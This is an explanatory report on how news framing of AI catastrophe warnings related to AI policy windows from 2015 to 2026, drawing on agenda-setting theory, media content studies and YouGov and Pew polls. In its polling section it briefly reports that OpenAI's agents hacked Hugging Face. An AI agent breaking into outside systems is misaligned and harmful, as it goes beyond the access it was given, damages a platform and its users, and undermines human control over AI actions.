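# How news framing of AI catastrophe has shaped policy windows since 2015

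## Policy windows, news frames and how to test their effect

Since 2015, news outlets have repeatedly reported warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Most waves of coverage began when researchers or company staff signed an open letter, testified before a legislature or publicly resigned. Over the same years, governments held summits on AI safety, set up new institutes, obtained promises from companies and passed some laws. Observers disagree about how the coverage and the policy are connected. Some credit the alarm with getting politicians to consider the risks of the most capable systems at all. Others argue that it drew attention away from the harms AI already causes, or that it provoked a backlash that made regulation harder.

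Political scientists have asked for decades how news framing affects policy on crime, oil spills and nuclear power. Most of the concepts for answering that question about AI come from their work.

### Agenda-setting and framing

Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues win attention while most do not. Officials and the public can attend to only a few problems at a time, so they neglect many, including grave ones. Framing concerns what people take an issue to be about once they attend to it. A frame is the aspect of an issue that a text makes prominent, and it suggests what the problem is and how to respond to it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, give tobacco as an example. Over five decades people have seen it as a source of jobs and tax revenue, a legal product that harms those who choose to use it, and part of an epidemic, and each view suggests a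 different policy.

Reporters could accurately cover the May 2023 Senate hearing at which Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, testified in two different ways. One story uses a catastrophe frame, which presents AI mainly as a possible cause of mass death, loss of human control or extinction. It leads with Altman's fear of what happens if the technology goes wrong and ends with his proposal to license the most powerful models. The other story focuses on present harms, which are those AI already causes or is about to cause, such as bias, fraud, job loss and harm to children. It leads with lost jobs and faked election material and ends with labelling and privacy rules. Both stories put AI on the agenda, but a lawmaker who read only the first would see a different problem to solve from one who read only the second.

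People other than elected politicians can set the agenda. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) analysed opinion pieces about AI in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Its preliminary findings suggest that academics were steering the debate while politicians stayed relatively quiet.

### Three streams and a window

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon published an account of why the US federal government acts on some problems and leaves others alone. He described three streams that run more or less separately, rejecting the idea of a sequence in which officials spot a problem, civil servants work out the options and a politician picks the best one. In the problem stream, attention shifts from one condition to another as statistics, disasters and reports on existing programmes appear. In the policy stream, specialists such as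 congressional staff, academics and interest-group analysts write proposals, circulate them and trim them until colleagues find them workable and affordable, which usually takes far longer than a news story lasts. The politics stream consists of elections, the balance between parties, pressure from organised interests and officials' sense of the national mood.

A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, so that action becomes possible. Attention shifts faster than proposals can be drafted, so the proposal generally has to exist beforehand. This makes policy entrepreneurs important, because they keep a proposal ready and promote it when a window opens. Cairney and Zahariadis write that most windows close before anyone can exploit them. They also draw from Kingdon the point that attention to a problem may rise and hold only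 when policymakers know that a solution already exists. This makes it harder to treat attention as the cause and policy as the effect. For example, a senator with a bill has a reason to call a hearing, and the hearing makes news.

The Commons Library, an online collection of resources for campaigners, draws on Kingdon to list ways a policy window can close: the problem seems to have gone away, people conclude that the effort is going nowhere, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single alternative emerges. The last is a particular danger for AI, because people who share the alarm may want different things, such as a pause, a licensing system or an international treaty.

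An issue can reach the agenda without becoming law. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a refinement of Kingdon's theory by Herweg and colleagues, which separates an agenda window from a later decision window. In the agenda window, policy entrepreneurs join a problem to a proposal. In the decision window, party numbers and veto powers help settle whether the proposal passes. News coverage may well matter more in the agenda window.

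The theory is popular but imprecise. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited it, only 334 of which applied it. They also quote an earlier review's complaint that scholars share the theory's vocabulary but not its definitions. If an analyst finds a window wherever a law passed and denies there was one wherever a bill failed, no evidence can count against the theory. Analysts can avoid this by identifying the window from the attention, the proposals and the political mood before they look at the result.

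### Focusing events and what follows them

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue onto the agenda. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, gave the term a narrower definition. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), he defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, harms a definable area or community or reveals that it could be harmed in future, and becomes known to officials and the public at virtually the same time. Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will draw.

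A warning about AI fits this definition only partly. A resignation or an open letter is sudden, and everyone hears about it at the same time. But it describes a danger without doing any damage, and extinction would affect everyone, so no particular town or industry has a grievance to press. An AI system that broke into a hospital's computers would fit the definition much better.

Even real disasters often change little. The Exxon Valdez oil spill did end a long legislative deadlock and led to the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But school shootings repeatedly reach the American political agenda and seldom change policy, because the issue is so divisive that each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues caution that policy windows tend to open after experience has accumulated over several events. They also caution that a new law after a disaster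 does not prove that officials learned anything from it, since many such laws just give more money to existing programmes.

Anthony Downs argued in 1972, using the environment as his example, that public attention to a problem rises and fades in five stages: the problem exists but few people notice it; the public discovers it with alarm and is eager to solve it; people realise what a solution would cost; interest gradually declines; and the issue settles at a level of attention below its peak. Downs worked from impressions, but *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 changes in the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, counting each time the government founded, replaced or abolished an agency. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the height of public concern. Activity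 then fell, though not to its old level. In the five areas where Peters and Hogwood reported the comparison, it was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before. They acknowledge that agency counts are a rough measure, because a government can move an office without changing what it does. Still, an institute founded during a wave of alarm about AI could keep its staff and budget even if the alarm disappeared from the news within months.

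Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described policy change over longer periods as punctuated equilibrium. Most policy usually stays with a small community of specialists and changes in small steps. Where a single interest dominates that community, they call this a policy monopoly, which a favourable public image helps to protect. Sometimes a new image draws in outsiders and policy changes abruptly. Civilian nuclear power in the United States had such a monopoly while people associated it with progress and technical expertise, but lost it as opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage.

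American crime policy shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect of news coverage. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, compared press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called crime the nation's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it. All three rose together in the late 1960s. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Even with a long run of data on all three measures, Baumgartner and colleagues could not say which was the primary cause. Crime was also rising at the time, and there were riots in many cities.

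### Availability cascades

Alarm can also reinforce itself. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) builds on this to describe a social process called an availability cascade. Each public expression of a belief brings it more readily to mind and so makes it seem more plausible, which prompts further expressions. Some people join in because they have little information of their own and treat others' apparent beliefs as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Activists, officials and companies can all try to start a cascade deliberately, and they commonly do so through legislatures. A group supplies information to members of Congress, who hold a hearing at which the group testifies, and journalists then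 spread the message.

Kuran and Sunstein were mainly interested in scares they thought excessive, such as the one over chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State, but the same mechanism can spread true beliefs. They acknowledge that cascades can do good by breaking through public indifference, and that the same social pressure can also dampen concern about very serious dangers.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and his post drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg suggests that a cascade may explain the difference, and also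 that the public was readier to listen after turning against data centres earlier in 2026. These explanations are compatible, and neither depends on whether Coxon was right, so a warning's reach is poor evidence of whether it is true or hype.

### From a warning to a policy

These ideas suggest a causal chain in which someone issues a warning, news organisations cover it using a particular frame, the public grows concerned, lawmakers pay attention, and policy changes. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. For example, public concern may not produce salience, which is how important people consider an issue compared with others. Someone may be frightened of AI but still vote based on the cost of rent. Influence can also run in the opposite direction or skip steps, as when scientists brief a minister in private.

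Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, measured how public posts and news coverage about AI related to what members of the US Congress posted about it from 2017 to 2019. He collected about 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the AI hashtag, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, and used keywords to identify three frames: economic innovation, competition with other countries, and ethics, a broad category that included bias, human rights and safety. In a week when public posting about AI rose by one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing), members of Congress posted about AI roughly 22 percent more than usual. A one-standard-deviation rise in *Times* coverage went with about 13 percent more. Since Congress averaged fewer than seven such posts a week, these increases amount to one or two extra posts. The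 pattern held for the innovation frame. Schiff found no statistically significant link for ethics or competition, although ethics grew from almost nothing to about half of what Congress posted on AI.

Signé, summarising this work, writes that public attention "influences" lawmakers' agendas. Schiff more cautiously warns that the results can't safely be read as causal, because an outside event may have affected both the public and Congress. People who post with an AI hashtag are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, and his data end three years before ChatGPT.

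AI itself is the most troublesome of these outside influences. When a new model does something startling, it prompts scientists to issue warnings, reporters to write stories and officials to ask questions, so the stories will seem to have caused the officials' interest even if they had no effect. Lobbying is harder to see. Signé cites Khanal and colleagues, who describe the largest technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" that draw attention to some problems over others, present their platforms as solutions and pay for both lobbying and research. A company may therefore supply both the alarming quotation in a news story and the draft rule. Some policies were also already under way. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, so the alarm of 2023 cannot explain why the law exists, though it might explain some of its clauses.

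### The outcome scale and the four checks

Comparing cases as unlike as a United Nations negotiation and a state law takes a common measure. The two devices that follow are this report's own and have no standing in the academic literature. The first is an outcome scale with five steps:

1. Talk, which includes speeches, hearings, resolutions and bills that fail.
2. A new body or summit, such as an institute, an advisory panel or a regular meeting of governments.
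3. A voluntary commitment, where companies or states promise something specific but face no legal penalty for breaking the promise.
4. A binding rule, whether a law, a regulation or a treaty.
5. A rule that authorities enforce and that lasts.

The scale measures how far governments committed themselves, and a higher step is not always better policy. An institute with good staff and access to unreleased models may do more for safety than a statute with trivial duties.

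The second device is a set of four checks to apply to each case. The first check is what was under way before the coverage began. If drafts or negotiations already existed, coverage can account only for what changed afterwards. The second is whether officials cited the warning, for example in a speech or the preamble to a law. This evidence is useful but not strong, because politicians also quote warnings to support decisions they made for other reasons, and may act on a warning without mentioning it. The third is whether the measure fits the risk. A rule about labelling AI-made images, passed amid talk of extinction, may be a good rule and still do nothing about loss of control. The fourth is whether the measure lasted after attention moved on or a new government took office.

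Here, serious governance of AI risk means measures that could plausibly reduce the chance or scale of grave harm from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) without depending on the goodwill of the companies that build it. At a minimum, someone outside the company must be able to find out what a model can do and require changes. Most outcomes on the first three steps of the scale fall short of that, though some make it easier to achieve later. Rules on present harms can be serious governance of those harms, but following alarming news coverage doesn't make them a response to catastrophic risk.

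Whether alarm helped or hindered policy depends heavily on what it is compared with. Almost any AI safety summit looks like progress compared with a world in which nobody had warned of catastrophe, but it may look like a distraction compared with one in which reporters had given the same space to fraud and bias. The counterfactual used here keeps AI progress, lobbying and the volume of AI news as they were, and changes only the frame, so that the coverage no longer makes catastrophe prominent. Alarm helped if policy went further up the scale, or fitted the risk better, than it would have in that world. It hindered if policy did worse, for instance because opponents could use talk of extinction to make a modest bill look hysterical. Nobody can observe that world, so a verdict on any one case has to rest on dates, drafts, what officials wrote at the time and comparisons with places where the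 coverage was different.

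## How much AI news has been about catastrophe, 2015 to 2026

Many people who build AI think the press is obsessed with killer robots. Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that he has heard this complaint from computer scientists and technologists in private. He also cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes about an "AI panic" in which journalists emphasize possible extinction and so divert attention from problems such as discrimination.

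In every study that counted articles about something close to catastrophe, they made up a small minority of AI coverage, far fewer than articles about business or present harms. But coverage of AI grew so fast after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 that the number of alarming stories multiplied.

### How researchers count

In a content analysis, researchers choose outlets, dates and search words, and collect a sample of articles that match. They then write a codebook, which lists categories and explains when to apply each one, and people or software use it to code every article. To check whether the categories are clear, two or more coders work through the same articles separately, and the researchers measure how far they agree. Most measures correct for matches that occur by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A score above 0.8 generally counts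 as good.

In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) searched five widely read US newspapers for "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to September 2018. They found 2,485 articles, most of them in the *New York Times*, and drew a random sample of 399, keeping each newspaper and year in proportion. Three graduate students coded the articles by hand for their main topic, the risks and benefits they mentioned and the kinds of people they quoted. The coders' agreement on a test batch of 40 articles averaged 0.8.

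Software can process far more text than human coders can, but it misses context. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) used both methods to analyse articles from eight US, British, German and Swiss newspapers. Human coders attributed 3.2 percent of the framing statements to politicians. The software classified 32.8 percent of all voices as politicians, largely because it counted people who were only mentioned in an article as well as those who spoke in it. Where articles discussed AI as progress, the methods also disagreed about tone, with human coders finding mostly favourable views and the software mostly unfavourable ones.

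Search terms can also match unrelated articles. In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) searched for the names of language models, including Google's PaLM. Because this also matched the ordinary word "palm", they required the company's name to appear as well.

How researchers define existential risk can matter more than any of this, as two studies by the same team show. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used an OpenAI model to list and classify the harms in English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It gave existential risk its own category, which covered human extinction, loss of control and AI systems that work against human interests. In North America, 6.7 percent of the articles that reported a harm fell into that category. *Informing AI Risk Assessment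 with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covered six countries over the same period, used an existing list of seven risk types that has no separate category for extinction. The list puts extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with chatbots whose guardrails break easily. That broader category appeared in 20.0 percent of the US articles that reported a harm. Using the second figure as the share of catastrophe coverage would roughly triple the estimate.

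### The share of catastrophe in AI news

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) counted the articles with AI as a main subject in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. The three newspapers published very few until 2015. The number rose from 2016 to a peak in 2019, dipped, and then shot up in 2023.

Early research on AI news mostly measured its tone. Fast and Horvitz found that 30 years of *New York Times* coverage was consistently optimistic, although Xian and colleagues note that the pair also found growing concern about loss of control in the later years. Garvey and Maskal found no negative bias in *Times* articles from 1956 to 2018, or in a wider range of outlets over three months of 2017 and 2018. But an article's tone is a poor guide to whether it mentions catastrophe. An article about a hiring tool that rejects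 women is negative but isn't about extinction, and a cheerful profile of a company founder may include his fear that AI will kill everyone.

Four studies come closer to measuring coverage of catastrophe itself. Two are the study by Chuan and colleagues and the 27-country study. In the third, Vicsek and colleagues coded 208 articles in detail. The fourth, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles from 325 US sources for phrases that signal one of four frames: competition, killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush.

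| Study | Articles | Nearest measure of catastrophe | Most common rival category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | 399 from five US newspapers, 2009–2018 | Threats as main topic: 34 articles (8.5%) | Business and economy: 143 articles (36%) |
| Imbrie and colleagues | 125,567 US articles mentioning AI, 2012–2020 | Killer robots: 480 (0.4%) | Competition: 1,702 (1.4%) |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 from three US dailies, July 2021–June 2022 | Threat to humanity: "a few articles" | AI's shortcomings: 53% |
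| Allaham and colleagues (27 countries) | 16,312 reporting a harm, 2022–2024 | Existential risk: 7.2% | Societal risks: 50.6% |

The percentages differ partly because the researchers divided by different totals. Imbrie and colleagues counted every article that mentioned AI, including routine financial news, and more than 95 percent of these used none of the four frames. Their search for the killer robots frame matched fewer than one article in 200, even though it included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity" as well as terms from the debate on autonomous weapons. The frame's share of AI articles peaked in 2015, when campaigners against autonomous weapons were especially active, and had fallen to 0.2 percent by 2020.

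The 7.2 percent figure, by contrast, is a share of only the articles that reported harm. It represents about 1,180 articles, or just under 3 percent of the 42,853 AI articles that Allaham and colleagues had gathered. The figure is also approximate. The team kept categories in which the model found as few as 70 percent of the cases that human coders had found, so the model may have missed a fair number of existential warnings. Even after a generous correction, these warnings would be far less common than societal risks, which were mainly economic harm and political deception.

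In the 27-country study, existential risk ranked fifth of the six categories the team kept. Legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and bias came second, at 32.9 percent, followed by psychological effects and over-reliance at 14.2 percent and harmful content at 8.3 percent. Only environmental damage, at 1.9 percent, ranked lower than existential risk. In the older newspaper sample, threats were the fourth most common main topic, slightly ahead of ethics (25 articles), but Chuan and colleagues' "threats" label may cover more than extinction.

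They also found that newspapers tended to describe misuse, job losses and privacy problems in some detail, but were much less specific about threats to human existence. This vagueness matters for policy because legislators can more easily draft a remedy for a specific harm, such as a bank's software turning down Black applicants, than for a general warning that AI could end humanity.

The share of articles reporting a harm that also mentioned existential risk varied only modestly by region. It was 9.0 percent in Europe and the Middle East, 6.7 percent in North America, and lowest in Africa. These figures cover only free English-language articles, so they are a poor guide to coverage in French or Arabic. They also exclude most paywalled articles, including much of the elite press that legislators and their staff read.

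An outlet's politics made a modest difference too. Across the 27 countries, existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of harm articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-leaning ones. The share reached 23.1 percent in right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but that figure is based on very few articles. The US part of the six-country study suggests a sharper difference in what outlets mean by unsafe AI. In coverage of unsafe AI, left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable systems, while right-leaning ones wrote about mass harm, extinction and loss of control.

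Right-leaning US outlets still wrote more about other harms than about extinction. Of their articles on harm, 43.1 percent dealt with malicious use and 36.1 percent with discrimination or toxic content, and many of the examples concerned "woke" AI or the suppression of conservative views. In left-leaning outlets, the figures were 36.2 and 24.9 percent, with examples such as mortgage software that discriminated against people of colour. Before the end of 2024, catastrophe was a minor theme for both sides, and they disagreed much more openly about who biased AI was harming.

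### Why the share can fall while the number multiplies

Catastrophe's share of AI news doesn't measure how many catastrophe stories people see. In an invented example, a news site publishes 5,000 stories a month, including 100 about AI. Ten of those are mainly about AI catastrophe, a 10 percent share. A year later the site publishes the same number of stories, but 1,000 are about AI and 50 of those are mainly about catastrophe. The share has halved to 5 percent, although the number of catastrophe stories has risen fivefold. A specialist who reads only AI stories will find the coverage calmer than before. Someone who reads 500 of the site's stories at random each month used to see one about AI catastrophe, on average, and now sees five.

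*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Its summary says that media attention rose tenfold, but the monthly averages it reports rose from 132 articles to 842, a little more than sixfold. Even that could be somewhat too high, because the study collected articles through Google Search, which may favour newer pages.

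The number of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, rose from 15 to 100, but their share stayed at about 1.9 percent. Ryazanov and colleagues also used software to label the kinds of situation that individual words evoke, such as a warning or a catastrophe. The catastrophe label, which covers much more than extinction, rose from 65 uses to 442 in sentences about AI. Its share of all labels fell from about 0.13 to 0.12 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

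The tone did darken in other ways. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and warnings roughly tripled as a share of all labels. To find out why, two of the researchers read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar. Much of the increase came from concrete abuses such as fraud, but broad or unspecified threats from AI also about doubled, to between 28 and 31 percent of these sentences. By their count, unease about AI grew faster than talk of AGI. The sample ends in May 2023, so it includes only the first months of coverage of that year's open letters.

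The number of stories about AI catastrophe matters mainly for agenda-setting, since an official who sees five alarming stories a month is more likely to think about the danger than one who sees a single story. These stories' share of coverage matters more for framing. If 93 of every 100 articles about AI's harms concern something other than extinction, officials who follow the subject will probably think first of jobs, fraud and privacy when someone proposes a law.

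### Money, rivalry and ethics

Business has been the most persistent theme. Two-thirds of the articles that Chuan and colleagues coded touched on business and the economy. Zai and colleagues, who studied articles from November 2020 to November 2022, found that progress was the most common frame by either method. In their hand coding, progress accounted for 35.5 percent of statements and economic consequences for 13.1 percent, while ethics and morality came last. Zai and colleagues put predictions of apocalypse in the same category as euphoric claims that AI will save the world, so their totals don't measure alarm separately.

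The pattern continued in ChatGPT's first year. Of the 24,827 articles on generative AI that Xian and colleagues sorted by topic, 19 percent were about companies' technical progress, 16 percent about regulation and security, and 13 percent about business uses. They rated 66 percent of the articles as neutral and 28 percent as positive, which leaves about 6 percent negative. But about an eighth of their sample came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' own announcements, so that part is weak evidence of what journalists think is important.

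National differences were larger here than for existential risk. Regulation and security accounted for 35 percent of the Canadian articles and 31 percent of the British ones, while the largest category in India was companies' technical progress, at 38 percent. British and Canadian readers were therefore already seeing AI as a matter for governments, but mostly in articles about a mix of cybersecurity, legislation and ethics. Xian and colleagues did not count extinction separately.

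Competition was the most common of the four frames that Imbrie and colleagues searched for, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. The frame includes rivalry between companies as well as between the United States and China, so its count overstates geopolitical coverage. For *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (2022), Nguyen and Hekman used software to sort 3,098 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, published between January 2010 and May 2021, into 14 groups by the words they shared. A narrower measure of geopolitical coverage is their group on China and international politics, which had 112 articles, compared with 110 on AI weapons and 294 on governance. Governance articles rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019.

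Nguyen and Hekman also searched for four present-day risks, and more than half of the articles mentioned at least one. Bias came up in 931 articles, surveillance in 756, cybercrime or cyberwar in 621 and false information in 279. Of the articles on governance, 69 percent mentioned bias and 60 percent surveillance. So years before ChatGPT, readers of these four outlets were learning that governments might need to regulate AI because it was unfair or intrusive. The word list had no entry for extinction, so the study didn't measure how often that came up.

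### Who gets quoted

Companies have had more say in the coverage than their critics. Brennen and Nielsen's 2018 study, *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. According to Nielsen, nearly 60 percent of the articles were tied to a company's product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. In Chuan and colleagues' American sample, 64.7 percent of articles cited someone from business and 29.1 percent cited a scientist. In Swedish opinion pages, by contrast, academics seem to have led the debate, perhaps because people write opinion pieces on their own initiative while reporters often start from an announcement.

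Vicsek and colleagues show how much the choice of sources can affect a story. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 71 percent of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, but in only 12 percent of those that quoted nobody with such a stake. Of the 208 articles, 155 quoted someone from a company, 35 someone from government and 8 an activist. The *Wall Street Journal* was the most favourable of the three papers and the *Washington Post* the most critical. Overall, the papers were more inclined to express disappointment with AI than to hype it. The study appeared in 2026, but its articles date from the year before ChatGPT's release, so their cautious tone can't be assumed to hold for recent coverage.

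Nielsen also cites a review by Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and framed AI in economic terms. Together with the measured shares, this is strong evidence that AI coverage up to 2024 was not mostly about catastrophe. Weiss-Blatt's complaint about distraction is harder to settle. Present harms received several times as much coverage as extinction, so they plainly were not crowded out, but a count can't show whether they would have received more without the extinction warnings.

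The prominence of industry sources is weaker evidence against the doom claim than it looks. Company heads have issued some of the best-known warnings themselves, and Imbrie and colleagues found that Elon Musk was the person mentioned most in articles about killer robots. A story can therefore rely entirely on industry sources and still be about catastrophe. Such a story may even serve a company's interests by making its product seem powerful.

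Counting articles also doesn't show how they present the danger. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of the *New York Times*, the Dutch *Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that all three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change, and repeatedly assumed that AI's arrival is inevitable even if its course is uncertain. Magalhães argues that this assumption served the interests of large technology companies. An article that compares AI to the atomic bomb may still give readers little reason to demand a law if it leaves them thinking that nobody could stop AI.

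None of these studies includes articles published after 2024, so they can't show whether catastrophe took up a larger share of the news during the surge of autumn 2026. Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread widely on social media, but newspapers may have given most of their AI coverage that month to earnings and new products. To find out, someone would have to code that autumn's articles using the same categories as an earlier study.

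## What polls show about public fear of AI and its political weight

Polls are the best evidence of how the public responded to news coverage of AI. Since 2023, roughly four in ten Americans have said they are concerned that AI will end the human race, and polls with looser wording have produced figures above 70 percent. But when interviewers ask Americans to name the country's most important problem, about one in a hundred mentions technology of any kind. Whether a politician expects voters to punish inaction on AI or not to notice it may therefore depend on which of these results they see.

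### One question, asked since 2023

Pollsters rarely repeat their questions about AI. Our World in Data, a site that charts long-run statistics, lists two YouGov surveys among the few that track American attitudes over time. In one, the polling company asks workers whether they fear automation, and in the other it asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence.

The most useful series on extinction also comes from YouGov. In April 2023, it asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI might bring the human race to an end. Forty-six percent were concerned, 19 percent very and 27 percent somewhat (YouGov, 2023). The table lists this and later results alongside some prominent warnings.

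| Date | Warning | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter calls for a six-month pause in some AI development | |
| April 2023 | | 46% |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety statement on extinction | |
| November 2023 | | 43% |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike leaves OpenAI | |
| March 2025 | | 37% |
| June 2025 | | 43% |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

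YouGov first asked the question in April, within two weeks of the pause letter. It had no earlier reading, so nobody can tell whether the letter raised concern. By the time YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published its statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Concern was nevertheless slightly lower than in April. If the summer's warnings frightened many people, the effect had worn off by then.

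Concern then fell to 37 percent by March 2025, before YouGov (2025) found 43 percent in June. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If March's was similar, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 6 points, so the rebound is barely large enough to take seriously. The open letters were two years old by then, and Americans were becoming more negative about AI in general. The share who expected it to harm society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025. Between March and June, more people also became very concerned about deepfakes and distrustful of AI's accuracy. Fear of extinction may have risen as part of this wider distrust, but worry about jobs did not increase. The share of workers concerned about losing their job or some hours to AI held at about 35 percent, and the share who expected AI to cut jobs in their industry fell from 48 percent in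 August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025.

The September 2026 figures come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The national figure was higher than in June 2025, unless people in the political middle were much less worried than conservatives.

Even if concern rose sharply right after a warning, the warning might not be the cause. In the weeks around Coxon's resignation, Americans also heard the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI call for slower development, and read that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Any of these events might have raised concern, and so might people's own use of AI. In a second YouGov poll from April 2023, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Regular users may differ in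 other ways, such as age, but the spread of chatbots could have raised concern independently of the news. An experiment that shows a warning to some people and not to others avoids this problem.

### Britain, and a more general unease

The clearest rise after heavy coverage was in Britain, where YouGov (2023) had asked people since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Five percent chose robots or AI in 2016, 7 percent in February 2022, and 17 percent shortly after the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. No other cause gained support in the 15 months between the 2022 and 2023 polls. YouGov linked the rise to the headlines, but ChatGPT was also released in that period, and with no poll in between, the effects of the two can't be separated.

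The share of Britons who thought extinction likely in their lifetime stayed between 9 and 11 percent. The causes they had in mind changed, but AI still trailed far behind nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (38 percent) and pandemics (29 percent). Only 17 percent said that AI first made them think of its apocalyptic potential, while 52 percent thought first of everyday matters such as jobs.

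Britons did, however, become much keener on preparation. Sixty-four percent wanted the government to draw up realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points in a year and 37 since 2016. That put AI level with meteorites and volcanic eruptions. This is a modest demand, since people can want a plan for a threat without expecting it to happen. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which YouGov published in September 2026 after a week of new warnings, reported growing concern.

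The Pew Research Center asks Americans more broadly whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern has grown over the years and is still rising among young adults. In late June 2026, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*. Pew finished interviewing more than two months before Coxon resigned, so a narrow majority was already uneasy about AI before the September warnings.

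Much of that unease is about work. In the same survey, 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent two years earlier. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of American workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Rising "concern about AI" in polls may therefore owe little to talk of extinction.

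### How the wording moves the number

YouGov's first poll drew the fair complaint that it could have primed respondents to be afraid. Before asking about extinction, it told them that technology leaders feared "profound risks to society and humanity". A few days later, YouGov ran the second poll, with 1,000 adult citizens. It first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, then let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity and listed AI among nine possible causes. Concern about AI was again 46 percent, so the order of the questions had made little difference.

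On the longer list of causes, 66 percent of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and as many about a world war, followed by 53 percent for a pandemic and 52 percent for climate change. AI came fifth. But a quarter were also concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten about all nine causes, so some people will apparently express concern about almost any catastrophe a pollster describes. Only 43 percent were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than were concerned about extinction by AI, even though the general category includes AI. YouGov called this an instance of the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific scenario seems more plausible than the broader category it belongs to.

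In early 2026, 41 percent of 2,177 citizens surveyed by YouGov were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. That is lower than the two-thirds of Americans who were concerned about nuclear weapons alone in 2023, even though nuclear weapons are a technology. Respondents may have been thinking of smartphones and social media, which the survey also covered.

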